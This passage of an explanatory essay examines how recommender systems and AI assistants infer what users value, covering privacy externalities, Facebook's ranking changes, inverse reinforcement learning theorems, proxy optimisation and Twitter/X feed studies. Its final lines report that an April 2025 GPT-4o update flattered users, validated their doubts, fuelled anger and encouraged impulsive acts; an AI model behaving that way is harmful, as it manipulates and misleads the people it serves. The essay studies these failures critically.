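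If everyone would like a new gadget equally once they knew it well, and the market is so large that the pooled data reveal its value exactly, G_all and G_others are both 1. If Alice's own impression explains only 10% of the variation, the externality is 0.45 − 0.375, or +0.075, so she gains from other people's disclosures. If it explains half, the externality is 0.25 − 0.375, or −0.125, and she loses. The harm in this model comes from a seller who uses the data to raise prices. If a company used the same data only to recommend things, more people would gain, which is a good part of the case for learning preferences from others.

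Whether the externality is positive or negative, the company has to pay each person only for what their own data add. Anonymity protects people from personalised prices, but Bergemann and colleagues show that it also drives this payment towards zero as the number of people grows, because leaving one person out hardly changes the combined data. Total payments stay below a fixed limit, while the company's revenue grows in proportion to the number of people. If the data include names, each person keeps some bargaining power, since nobody else can reveal what is peculiar to them.

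### What individual consent can protect

People usually consent to data collection individually, and correlation between people weakens the control this gives them. If Alice refuses in the first example above, the company can still get 64% of what it wanted from Ben's data. If she deletes her account, the company can still use Ben's data to make inferences about her.

Alice's agreement to give up her data, even for very little, is also poor evidence of what her privacy is worth to her. People often tell researchers that they value privacy and then give up their data for very little, which some economists have taken as evidence that they don't mind. Bergemann and colleagues suggest instead that people may accept little for their data because others have already disclosed so much. This explanation requires Alice to have some idea of how much her friends reveal, which many people probably don't.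 She may simply have clicked "accept" to get to the next page.

It is harder to say whose consent is needed. When Ben uploads his address book, he hands over Alice's phone number, and it seems reasonable to want her permission (European data protection law covers people without accounts too). But when he tells a company that he likes astronomy, the information is about him. Requiring Alice's consent because she probably likes it too would give her, and every other friend, a veto over what he says about himself.

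The size of the problem depends on how strongly friends' tastes are correlated, and 0.8 is very high for two friends. Goel and Goldstein's study of adverts suggests that a single contact often reveals little. But many weak clues can add up, and they do not have to come from friends. Online shops routinely use the purchases of strangers with similar histories to predict what a customer will buy, so Alice could still be predictable from the data of people she has never met, even if she left every social network.

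### Utilities that include friends

People often want their friends to be happy, and a model that leaves this out will misjudge them. Alice may prefer a science film when she is alone and a comedy when Ben comes round, because she enjoys the evening more if he does. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, in *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, give a formula for this kind of preference:

uⱼ(a) = wⱼⱼ · rⱼ(a) + Σₖ wⱼₖ · rₖ(a)

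Here uⱼ(a) is how satisfied person j is with option a overall, and rⱼ(a) is how much j likes it for its own sake. The sum runs over j's friends, and wⱼₖ is the weight that j gives to friend k, with each person's weights adding up to one. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier call this the local model. In their global model, j cares about friends' overall satisfaction, so uₖ(a) replaces rₖ(a) in the sum. Ben's satisfaction then depends on that of his own friends, so Alice indirectly cares about people she may not know.

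The global version has exactly one solution as long as everyone gives their own tastes a positive weight. If two people each care only about the other's happiness, the formula cannot determine how happy either one is.

The choice of model can change the result completely. In an example from the paper, with names and films added here, four friends choose a film together. Alice ranks the science film first, then the comedy, then the thriller. Ben also wants the science film but prefers the thriller to the comedy. Chloe's order is comedy, science film, thriller, and Dan's is thriller, comedy, science film. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, multiplied by the total weight that the person's tastes carry in the group:

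| Model | Alice's weight | Ben's weight | Chloe's weight | Dan's weight | Science film | Comedy | Thriller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tastes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **5** | 4 | 3 |
| Local | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 | **5.1** | 3.2 |
| Global | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 2.36 | 2.6 | 4.4 | **5.0** |

The thriller wins in the global model even though only Dan ranks it first and two of the others rank it last. Dan's tastes count almost nine times as much as Ben's because the others care about him, directly or through one another. They may all want this, but it gives people with few friends less say. This is partly why the philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s to counting preferences about other people's lives. If everyone's own wishes should count equally, adding the wishes of the people who care about Dan counts him more than once.

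A company using such a model has to find the weights. Users could state them, but Salehi-Abari and Boutilier suggest that in some settings software could estimate them from the social network. How often two people interact is an easy proxy, and X already uses something like it when it raises the weight of a predicted reply between people who follow each other. But frequency may not reflect how much someone cares, since Alice may write to her landlord more often than to her sister. It is also easy to confuse Alice's concern for Ben with Ben's wish for her attention. Her wish for him to be happy is one of her own preferences, but a company that counts his wish for her to look at his holiday photos is deciding how much of her time he should get.

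### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to give friends more weight on a very large scale. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that its product teams would focus on helping people have more "meaningful social interactions" rather than on relevant content. Facebook said the aim was well-being, citing research suggesting that people benefit from interacting with those they care about, while passive scrolling can make them feel worse. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

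*Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Facebook helped to fund, uses the company's public statements to reconstruct how it ranked posts. Facebook asked a survey panel of thousands of people which content had been most meaningful to them. It used a model to predict which posts a user would want to interact with friends about, and ranked those higher. Users therefore helped to define a meaningful interaction, although nobody had asked them whether Facebook should optimise for it.

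Facebook's internal signals were cruder than "meaningful" suggests. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from leaked documents that the company measured success in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. As reported, the scale did not distinguish a friendly comment from an angry one. It measured friends' activity rather than their satisfaction, which is what Salehi-Abari and Boutilier's formula uses.

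One part of the system, "downstream MSI", was even less connected to the friends' interests. It raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Alice could therefore see a quarrel partly because strangers several steps away were likely to join in.

Internal research found some benefits from the change. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had become worse. Company researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. They also reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.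 According to the documents, the company had a second motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017, and it worried that people might eventually leave. The new ranking slowed the fall in comments.

The complaints from parties and publishers are weaker evidence, because both groups had their own reasons to blame the algorithm and political debate in several countries was getting angrier anyway. The tests of downstream MSI are more convincing because Facebook altered that one part of the ranking, for civic and health posts, and found that less false content spread. It made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When the team proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to an internal memo, would not launch the extension if it significantly reduced the interactions the company was measuring. In August 2021 Facebook said it was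 gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, which research had traced to long before social media. That is true, but the company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that the change rewarded outrage on Facebook. Lars Backstrom, the vice president for ranking, came closer to answering them when he said that people will exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to track this down. As Partnership on AI pointed out, Facebook never published an evaluation of whether the change improved anyone's well-being.

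The parts of the change that favoured close friends seem to have worked fairly well, and most of the reported damage came from rewarding comments and reshares. The episode is therefore only weak evidence against giving friends more weight in a feed, but much stronger evidence against using the volume of their reactions to measure what they want.

### What assistants store about other people

AI assistants learn about a user's friends from what the user tells them. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, one of its examples was a user who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish. ChatGPT can later suggest a jellyfish for the child's birthday card. An assistant that remembers Ben's nut allergy can choose a restaurant that suits both him and Alice. Software that records a user's screen, as Zhao and colleagues' did, can also capture anything friends have written that appears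 on it.

OpenAI's help pages disclosed little about how ChatGPT uses past chats, so it is hard to find out how much assistants draw on what users say about other people. Those accounts are also one-sided. A feed at least infers Ben's tastes from what he did, whereas Alice's assistant has only her version of him, which she may have typed during an argument.

The controls also belong to the user. If Alice calls Ben unreliable after a quarrel and the assistant saves it, she can delete the note once they have made up. Ben cannot see or correct it, and if Alice forgets about it, the assistant may keep advising her not to count on him.

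## Why behaviour does not settle what a person values

A company can predict Alice's choices very well and still be wrong about what she values. To infer her values from her choices, the company has to assume something about how she chooses. Recording more of her choices cannot confirm that assumption, because a different assumption, combined with different values, would predict the same choices.

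### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in a general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, every reward function would fit that behaviour as long as the observer could choose a planner to go with it.

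Suppose Alice always picks the game clip when her feed offers her one game clip and one astronomy clip. At least three explanations fit:

| Reward for game clip | Reward for astronomy | How Alice chooses | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest reward | Game clip |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest reward | Game clip |
| 0 | 0 | Has no preference and picks game clips out of habit | Game clip |

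A company that believes the first explanation should show her more game clips. If it believes the second, it should show her more astronomy, and if it believes the third, what it shows her makes no difference. The second and third explanations are absurd for a real person, but her choices do not rule them out. Nor do they rule out the more plausible explanation that she values astronomy more but picks game clips on impulse.

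Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not settle what Alice values. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Any explanation that reproduces all of Alice's behaviour needs a program at least about as long as the shortest one that merely generates the behaviour. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines to that shortest program, such as "give 1 to whatever she would do and 0 to everything else", so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity also can't distinguish an explanation from its opposite, since it takes only two minus signs to turn someone who maximises R into someone who minimises −R.

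A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which of Alice's choices are mistakes and how serious. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include details like that.

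The theorem matters in practice even though no company would seriously consider that Alice is trying to get what she hates, because the company can dismiss this possibility only by assuming something that it did not learn from her behaviour. Acting cautiously does not avoid the problem. If the company makes no assumptions, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

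### Noise and strength of preference

Assuming that people usually choose what is better for them rules out the strangest explanations of their behaviour, but it does not show how strong their preferences are. In the exponential model, only the reward gap between two options multiplied by β (how reliably a person picks the better option) can be inferred from choices. If Alice picks crisps over fruit 73% of the time, this product is about 1, so the gap is about 1 if β is 1, but about 2 if β is 0.5.

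For many purposes this does not matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that a company that gets only β wrong will still rank all the possible ways of acting for Alice in the right order. Doubling every gap leaves the order unchanged. They also proved that the company can identify what is best for her under a much weaker condition, that she picks the best option more often than any other. By contrast, a model that assumes she always picks the best option tolerates no error.

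The scale of people's preferences matters when a company compares them. Suppose Ben picks fruit over crisps 73% of the time, Alice picks crisps over fruit just as often, and an assistant has to order one snack for both of them. If they choose equally carefully, their preferences cancel out. If Alice has a β (a measure of how carefully someone chooses) of 0.5 and Ben has a β of 1, the difference in value between the two snacks is twice as large for Alice, and the assistant should order crisps. If their β values are swapped, the assistant should order fruit. Ben and Alice make the same choices in all three cases, so the assistant can't tell from their choices alone which snack to order.

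The same person may also choose more carefully at some times than at others, so her β can vary. Suppose Alice picks astronomy over news 88% of the time in the morning, and game clips over news 73% of the time at night. A company that sets β to 1 throughout will conclude that astronomy is worth 2 more to her than news and that game clips are worth only 1 more. But if β is 2 in the morning and 0.5 at night, astronomy is worth 1 more than news and game clips are worth 2 more, so she prefers game clips to astronomy. Allowing for tiredness therefore does not always favour the more respectable option.

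### An impulsive and a reflective self

The exponential model treats mistakes as random, but people on social media often make the same mistake repeatedly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to eating crisps at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl may refill it, even though the guest who emptied it was hoping someone would take it away.

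In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees one item at a time. The impulsive self reacts first. With probability p, an item appeals to it and the user goes on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v to it on average, and after that further items are worth nothing. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. They count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare:

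welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The user wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. She then watches another p/(1 − p) items that she does not want, losing W on each. Her reflective self anticipates this, and she does not open the app if it expects her welfare to be negative.

Suppose that q is 90%, v is 1.5 and W is 1. Alice then wants 10 items per visit, and the results depend on how moreish they are:

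| Moreishness (p) | Items she wants | Unwanted items | Total watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 (if she visited) | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If the platform tests content that is harder and harder to stop watching, it sees Alice's visits get longer until she suddenly quits. The content that keeps her watching longest leaves her no better off than if she had never opened the app.

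The platform in this model has no advertisers, and its only goal is its users' welfare. It goes wrong because it can observe how many items Alice watches but not her welfare. A visit of 14 items might mean that the content is moreish and her welfare is 1, or that the content is good enough for her to want all 14 and her welfare is 7. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser add-on that reranks a feed for the user's benefit would have the same problem if it relied only on behaviour.

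Engagement can also be misleading when nothing is moreish. Suppose a platform replaces a short instructional video with a long series that answers the same question. If v falls to 1.2 and q rises to 95%, Alice watches 20 items instead of 10, but her welfare falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it is either more moreish or keeps them interested for longer with items of lower value.

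They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Welfare can even rise with moreishness if the more tempting items are also better. For example, if v rises from 1.5 to 1.7 as p rises from 0 to 50%, Alice's welfare increases from 5 to 6. Mixing content can also reduce the number of unwanted items. A feed with a p of 90% produces 9 unwanted items per visit, but replacing half its items with ones that have a p of 10% lowers the average to 50% and the number of unwanted items to 1. Break reminders work in a similar way in the model, since they are items that hardly anyone finds moreish.

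The model assumes that the reflective self is right, which is open to question. Some people disapprove of harmless fun on reflection, and a feed that served only their reflective selves might make their evenings duller without making them better off. The model also assumes that Alice can predict how much time she will waste. If she underestimates it, she may keep visiting even though it leaves her worse off, and the platform will never see her quit, which would have warned it of the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier. These results are consistent with the model but do not show that impulsiveness is the reason.

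### What the logs leave out

Even a company with the right theory of how people choose can reach wrong conclusions if its data lack something important. For example, a viewing log records that someone watched clips for 40 minutes, but not whether they regretted it the next morning. If two users watch the same clips for the same time and only one regrets it, their logs are identical, so the company infers the same preferences for both.

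Steinhardt and Evans give several examples of missing information in an essay on the problems of inferring values from behaviour. Someone walks to a café that has already closed. If a model assumes that they knew it was closed, it may infer that they wanted a walk, even though they wanted a drink. A model can also be wrong about what people were able to do. If it assumes that everyone could have used a setting buried in a menu, it may infer that those who never found it did not want it.

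Steinhardt and Evans use an example of procrastination to show how a model can assign high probability to a wrong conclusion. A woman has nine days to complete a tedious task, and she leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, since waiting gains her nothing. Steinhardt and Evans gave simulated data on her behaviour to a model that allowed only for random mistakes. After six days, the model assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally completed it, the model attributed her behaviour to a large amount of random noise and returned roughly to its initial estimate. A second model, which allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to immediate costs, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

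Companies usually check their models by testing how well they predict behaviour, but a model can pass this test and still be badly wrong about values. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would make it less accurate than the wrong one. A company that selects the more accurate model would then choose the wrong explanation. The danger is greater when the goal is offline. A platform may record a student reading Wikipedia every evening but not the exam she passes or the internship she gets because of it.

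### How much damage small errors do

No company will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads it to infer slightly wrong preferences or completely wrong ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that completely wrong preferences usually cannot be ruled out. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all possible ways of acting in the same order. For a wide class of models, including the exponential one, reward functions that are almost as far apart as possible can produce almost identical behaviour.

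This can easily happen when choices are close to random. With β at 1, Alice will pick astronomy 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more to her than game clips, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. An error of half a percentage point in measuring her behaviour is enough to reverse the inferred preference. If she really cares so little, the mistake hardly matters. But the percentages would be the same if the difference were a whole point and she chose very carelessly, and then the mistake could matter a lot.

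Skalse and Abate also show that even the smallest error about how much people discount the future can defeat any guarantee. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a reward tomorrow counts for 90% as much as the same reward today. Suppose a company assumes this factor and infers that a game clip takes 9,000 points from Alice today and gives her 10,000 tomorrow. These amounts cancel out, so they don't affect what the company predicts she will do. But if her true factor is 0.91, tomorrow's 10,000 points are worth 9,100 today, and anyone who combines the inferred rewards with the correct factor will value every game clip 100 points too highly. An equally small error in a model of the consequences of people's actions can have a similar effect.

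A program that returned such enormous numbers would look broken, and Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid these results. But it is hard to do this without also ruling out the true one, because people often make large sacrifices now for large benefits later, as when someone trains for a marathon.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof needs an artificial person whose behaviour is distorted at exactly the actions in the data. Under two conditions, they show that the error stays bounded:

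expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · D

D measures how far the model's predicted choices differ from the person's actual choices, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The number c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. If c is 2 and D is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most about 0.1. Halving D halves the bound, so work on better models of people should be worthwhile.

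One condition is that only one reward function fits the data best once the company has the correct model of how the person chooses. The other is a mathematical property called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if making chocolate more rewarding leads someone to choose it over vanilla, making it even more rewarding never leads them to switch back. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this reasonable-sounding requirement fails. Alice's behaviour in the two-selves model may be another exception, because she watches more as the clips become more tempting, but stays away altogether once they become tempting enough.

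They also tested the idea on a computer game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played it, and they often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then tried to infer the landing pad's position from the program's behaviour. They first assumed a nearly perfect player, and as they gradually made the assumed player more like the real ones, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

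This is encouraging, but the researchers had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the pad, and they knew the right answer. A company cannot calculate D for Alice, because D compares her behaviour with what the model would predict given her true rewards, which the company is still trying to find. Skalse and Abate add that there is hardly ever a single best-fitting reward function in practice. They also object to measuring errors by squared distance. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close by that measure but represent opposite preferences.

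Simulations suggest that identifying the right kind of bias matters more than knowing its exact strength. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that using the exponential model for people with some other systematic bias made the inferred rewards much worse. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often gave much better results than the exponential model. A company that knows Alice is short-sighted may therefore infer her preferences fairly well without knowing exactly how short-sighted she is. This is consistent with the theorem about discounting, which concerns what a company can guarantee rather than what usually happens.

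### Assumptions and learned biases

Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. These can't come from observation alone, but people make them all the time. If a friend misses a deadline, hardly anyone concludes that she wanted to. Since people often agree on such judgements, they must share some assumptions, and a company could try to build these into its models.

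The agreement has limits, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's welfare, which is a normative assumption. The assumption is reasonable, but a company that adopts it is judging how Alice should live, and no amount of data about her can settle that question.

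Another idea is to learn people's biases from data, along with what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people moving around a grid containing good and bad squares. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some were overconfident or underconfident about the risk of slipping, and some could not plan far ahead. The researchers trained a neural network to model how these people planned, then used it to infer what they wanted from their movements.

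Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a network can't learn both preferences and biases from behaviour alone, so the researchers tested two versions with extra assumptions. In one, they gave the network the simulated people's preferences in some tasks, so that it could learn their biases there and apply what it learned to the rest. In the other, training started from the assumption that people are close to rational. Learning the biases could give better results than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases, even when the researchers supplied some of the preferences.

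Better neural networks could reduce that drawback, as Shah and colleagues expected. But their method also requires people to plan in the same way across similar tasks, which is a harder problem. When Alice searches for a particular song, a company may know what she wants and could study the mistakes she makes in finding it. Those mistakes may reveal little about why she keeps scrolling at midnight, and the company has no examples of midnight scrolling where it knows what she wants.

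### Asking people and inferring their reasons

A company can learn some of what behaviour doesn't show by asking users. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking them how long they want to spend on a platform and comparing their answers with how long they stay. If Alice says she wants 10 items per visit and watches 14, then in their model p/(1 − p) is 4 and the content has a moreishness of 80%. Platforms could also ask how satisfied people are after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish, and the platform could help people stop sooner. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a platform might need only enough to learn which kinds of content it can safely rank by engagement.

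Reducing unwanted time to zero would be a poor target, because a platform could achieve it by driving everyone away. Survey answers also need interpretation because, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they are more behaviour that fits many combinations of values and habits. They can also change with the order of the questions. Surveys still help because their errors are likely to differ from those in clicks. Temptation affects what Alice watches at midnight more than what she says about it the next day, so if the two disagree, the company at least knows that one of them is misleading.

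A more ambitious approach is to infer what people believe and intend instead of only predicting what they will do. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win his money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites but lead to the same action. An observer who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about his confidence could tell which goal she had.

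Companies can't observe thoughts, but people often give AI assistants their reasons in writing, which they rarely do with a feed. Zhao and colleagues took a step towards using these reasons by developing a method for inferring motives from chat logs. If someone tells an assistant that they thought the café was open, it won't infer that they went out for a walk. But the company still has to decide what the words mean and whether they are accurate, and it can't settle this by checking which account best predicts the next click, for the reason that Steinhardt and Evans give. If Alice tells her assistant that she meant to stop after 10 clips and then watches another four, the company has to decide whether her statement or her viewing is better evidence of what she values.

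## What goes wrong when a company acts on an inaccurate model

A company's mistakes about what Alice values affect her only once it uses its estimates to choose her clips. They matter especially at the top of the ranking. A clip can score high because Alice would value it or because the model overrates it, so the highest-scoring clips include a disproportionate share of overrated ones.

### Choosing the highest score

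When a company picks the option with the highest predicted value, that prediction tends to be too high, even if the model's errors average zero across all the options. Suppose a feed can choose from 1,000 clips. Their values to Alice follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's scores contain random errors with the same average and spread. The best clip has a value of about 3.2. The clip with the highest score gets about 4.6, but its value is only about 2.3, so its score is about 2.3 points too high. The gap grows with the number of options, from 1.1 points with ten clips to 3.4 with a million. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the "optimizer's curse".

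Alice still does well in this example, because a clip worth 2.3 is much better than a random one, which is worth 0 on average. Random errors make the feed worse than its scores indicate, but not harmful.

Systematic errors can make a recommendation worse than a random pick. Suppose the model's scores are exactly right for 990 of 1,000 clips, and the other ten are clickbait. The clickbait clips are worth −2 to Alice on average, with the same spread as the rest, but the model overrates each by 5 points because people tend to click on them. The average error over the whole catalogue is only 0.05 points, so a researcher who tested the model on random clips would hardly notice a problem. But the top clickbait clip gets a score of about 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the best of the other clips, so it nearly always ranks first. It is worth about −0.5 to Alice, who would have been better off with a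 clip picked at random.

Platforms have found similar patterns in their own data. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarise a workshop of 18 experts, most of them from large platforms, in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They cite an internal Facebook analysis which found that users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had very high reach, especially if it was in the top 1 or 2%. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

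### Optimising an incomplete proxy

A proxy can also do damage when everything in it is accurate, if it leaves out something that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, illustrate this with a recommender whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy contains only the first two. Attention and screen space are limited, which means that the four compete with each other:

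utility = A + B + C + D

proxy = A + B

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Suppose that the feed starts out chronological, with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. The system then raises A and B together, at the expense of C and D, and none of the four can fall below zero. (The starting values are invented.)

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
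| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first, so a company that evaluated the system early would conclude that its proxy worked. Beyond the second row, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the gains in revenue and engagement. In the last step, the proxy rises by about 0.1 while utility falls by 1.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the same thing eventually happens with any fixed proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad. This is usually true when returns diminish, so that each further gain in revenue is worth less, or uses more resources, than the one before. Second, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. The further it can fall, the worse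 the final result, and there is no limit to the loss if the attribute can fall indefinitely.

The main step of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has settled on a final state in which some neglected attribute is still above its minimum. It could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy and get a higher score, so the state was not final. A better algorithm doesn't help, because it only finds these trades more reliably.

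The theorem describes where optimisation ends but not how soon the harm begins. A real company might stop near the second row of the table without knowing it. The model also assumes that improving one attribute always uses resources that could have gone to another. In practice, replacing a dull astronomy clip in a feed with a good one may improve all four attributes at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the company checks the state of the system and builds the new proxy from the attributes where a little more of the limited resources would do the most good. In the example, these are A and B at first, where extra resources do seven times as much good as in C and D. Once all four attributes reach 5, extra resources do equal good in each, and the company should stop. If it goes past that point, the next proxy should consist of C and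 D.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each round of correction improves utility if the system does not waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the company to keep up. If the system can also hold everything outside the current proxy constant, repeated correction leads to the best possible state. But the company has to know how much people currently care about diversity and well-being, which it left out of the proxy because they were hard to measure.

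Platforms sometimes benefit from correcting their proxies. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube began demoting videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing several quality measures from some users' rankings. Those users were more active after a month, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but less active after two years. Platforms often judge changes by two-week tests, which would have led to the wrong decision in both cases.

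### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's feed showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

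The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side after reading | −0.17 |
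| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

According to users themselves, Twitter's predictions were barely better than showing the newest tweets first, and for politics they were worse. This is a demanding comparison, because users had chosen the accounts in the chronological feed. But Twitter can't defend its ranking by saying that users follow angry people, because the ranking added anger beyond what those accounts supplied.

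Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. From each person's 20 or so tweets, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, and they made readers happier. They were also less hostile, but almost entirely because they included fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed included fewer tweets from the other side. People apparently cared more about avoiding attacks on their own side than about reducing hostility in general. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply, and people did not see more from their own side.

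This part of the study was exploratory. There were only 20 tweets per person to choose from, and about half of those had already been selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Above all, the simulated feed used people's actual answers, while a platform would have to predict nearly all of them.

A later study suggests how the mismatch might arise. In autumn 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users of X about their values, such as caring, tradition and conformity to rules. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking amplified, so X tended to promote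 posts expressing values its users cared about less.

Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies matched them much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts they object to. The ranking gives predicted replies much more weight than predicted likes (up to 27 times as much in the code that Twitter published in 2023), so it could be showing people more of what they argue with. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and their data on participants' activity in the day after the study included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. The overall result held up only partly when they repeated the study. For Democrats the correlation was again negative, at −0.20, but for Republicans it was slightly positive, at 0.04.

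### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

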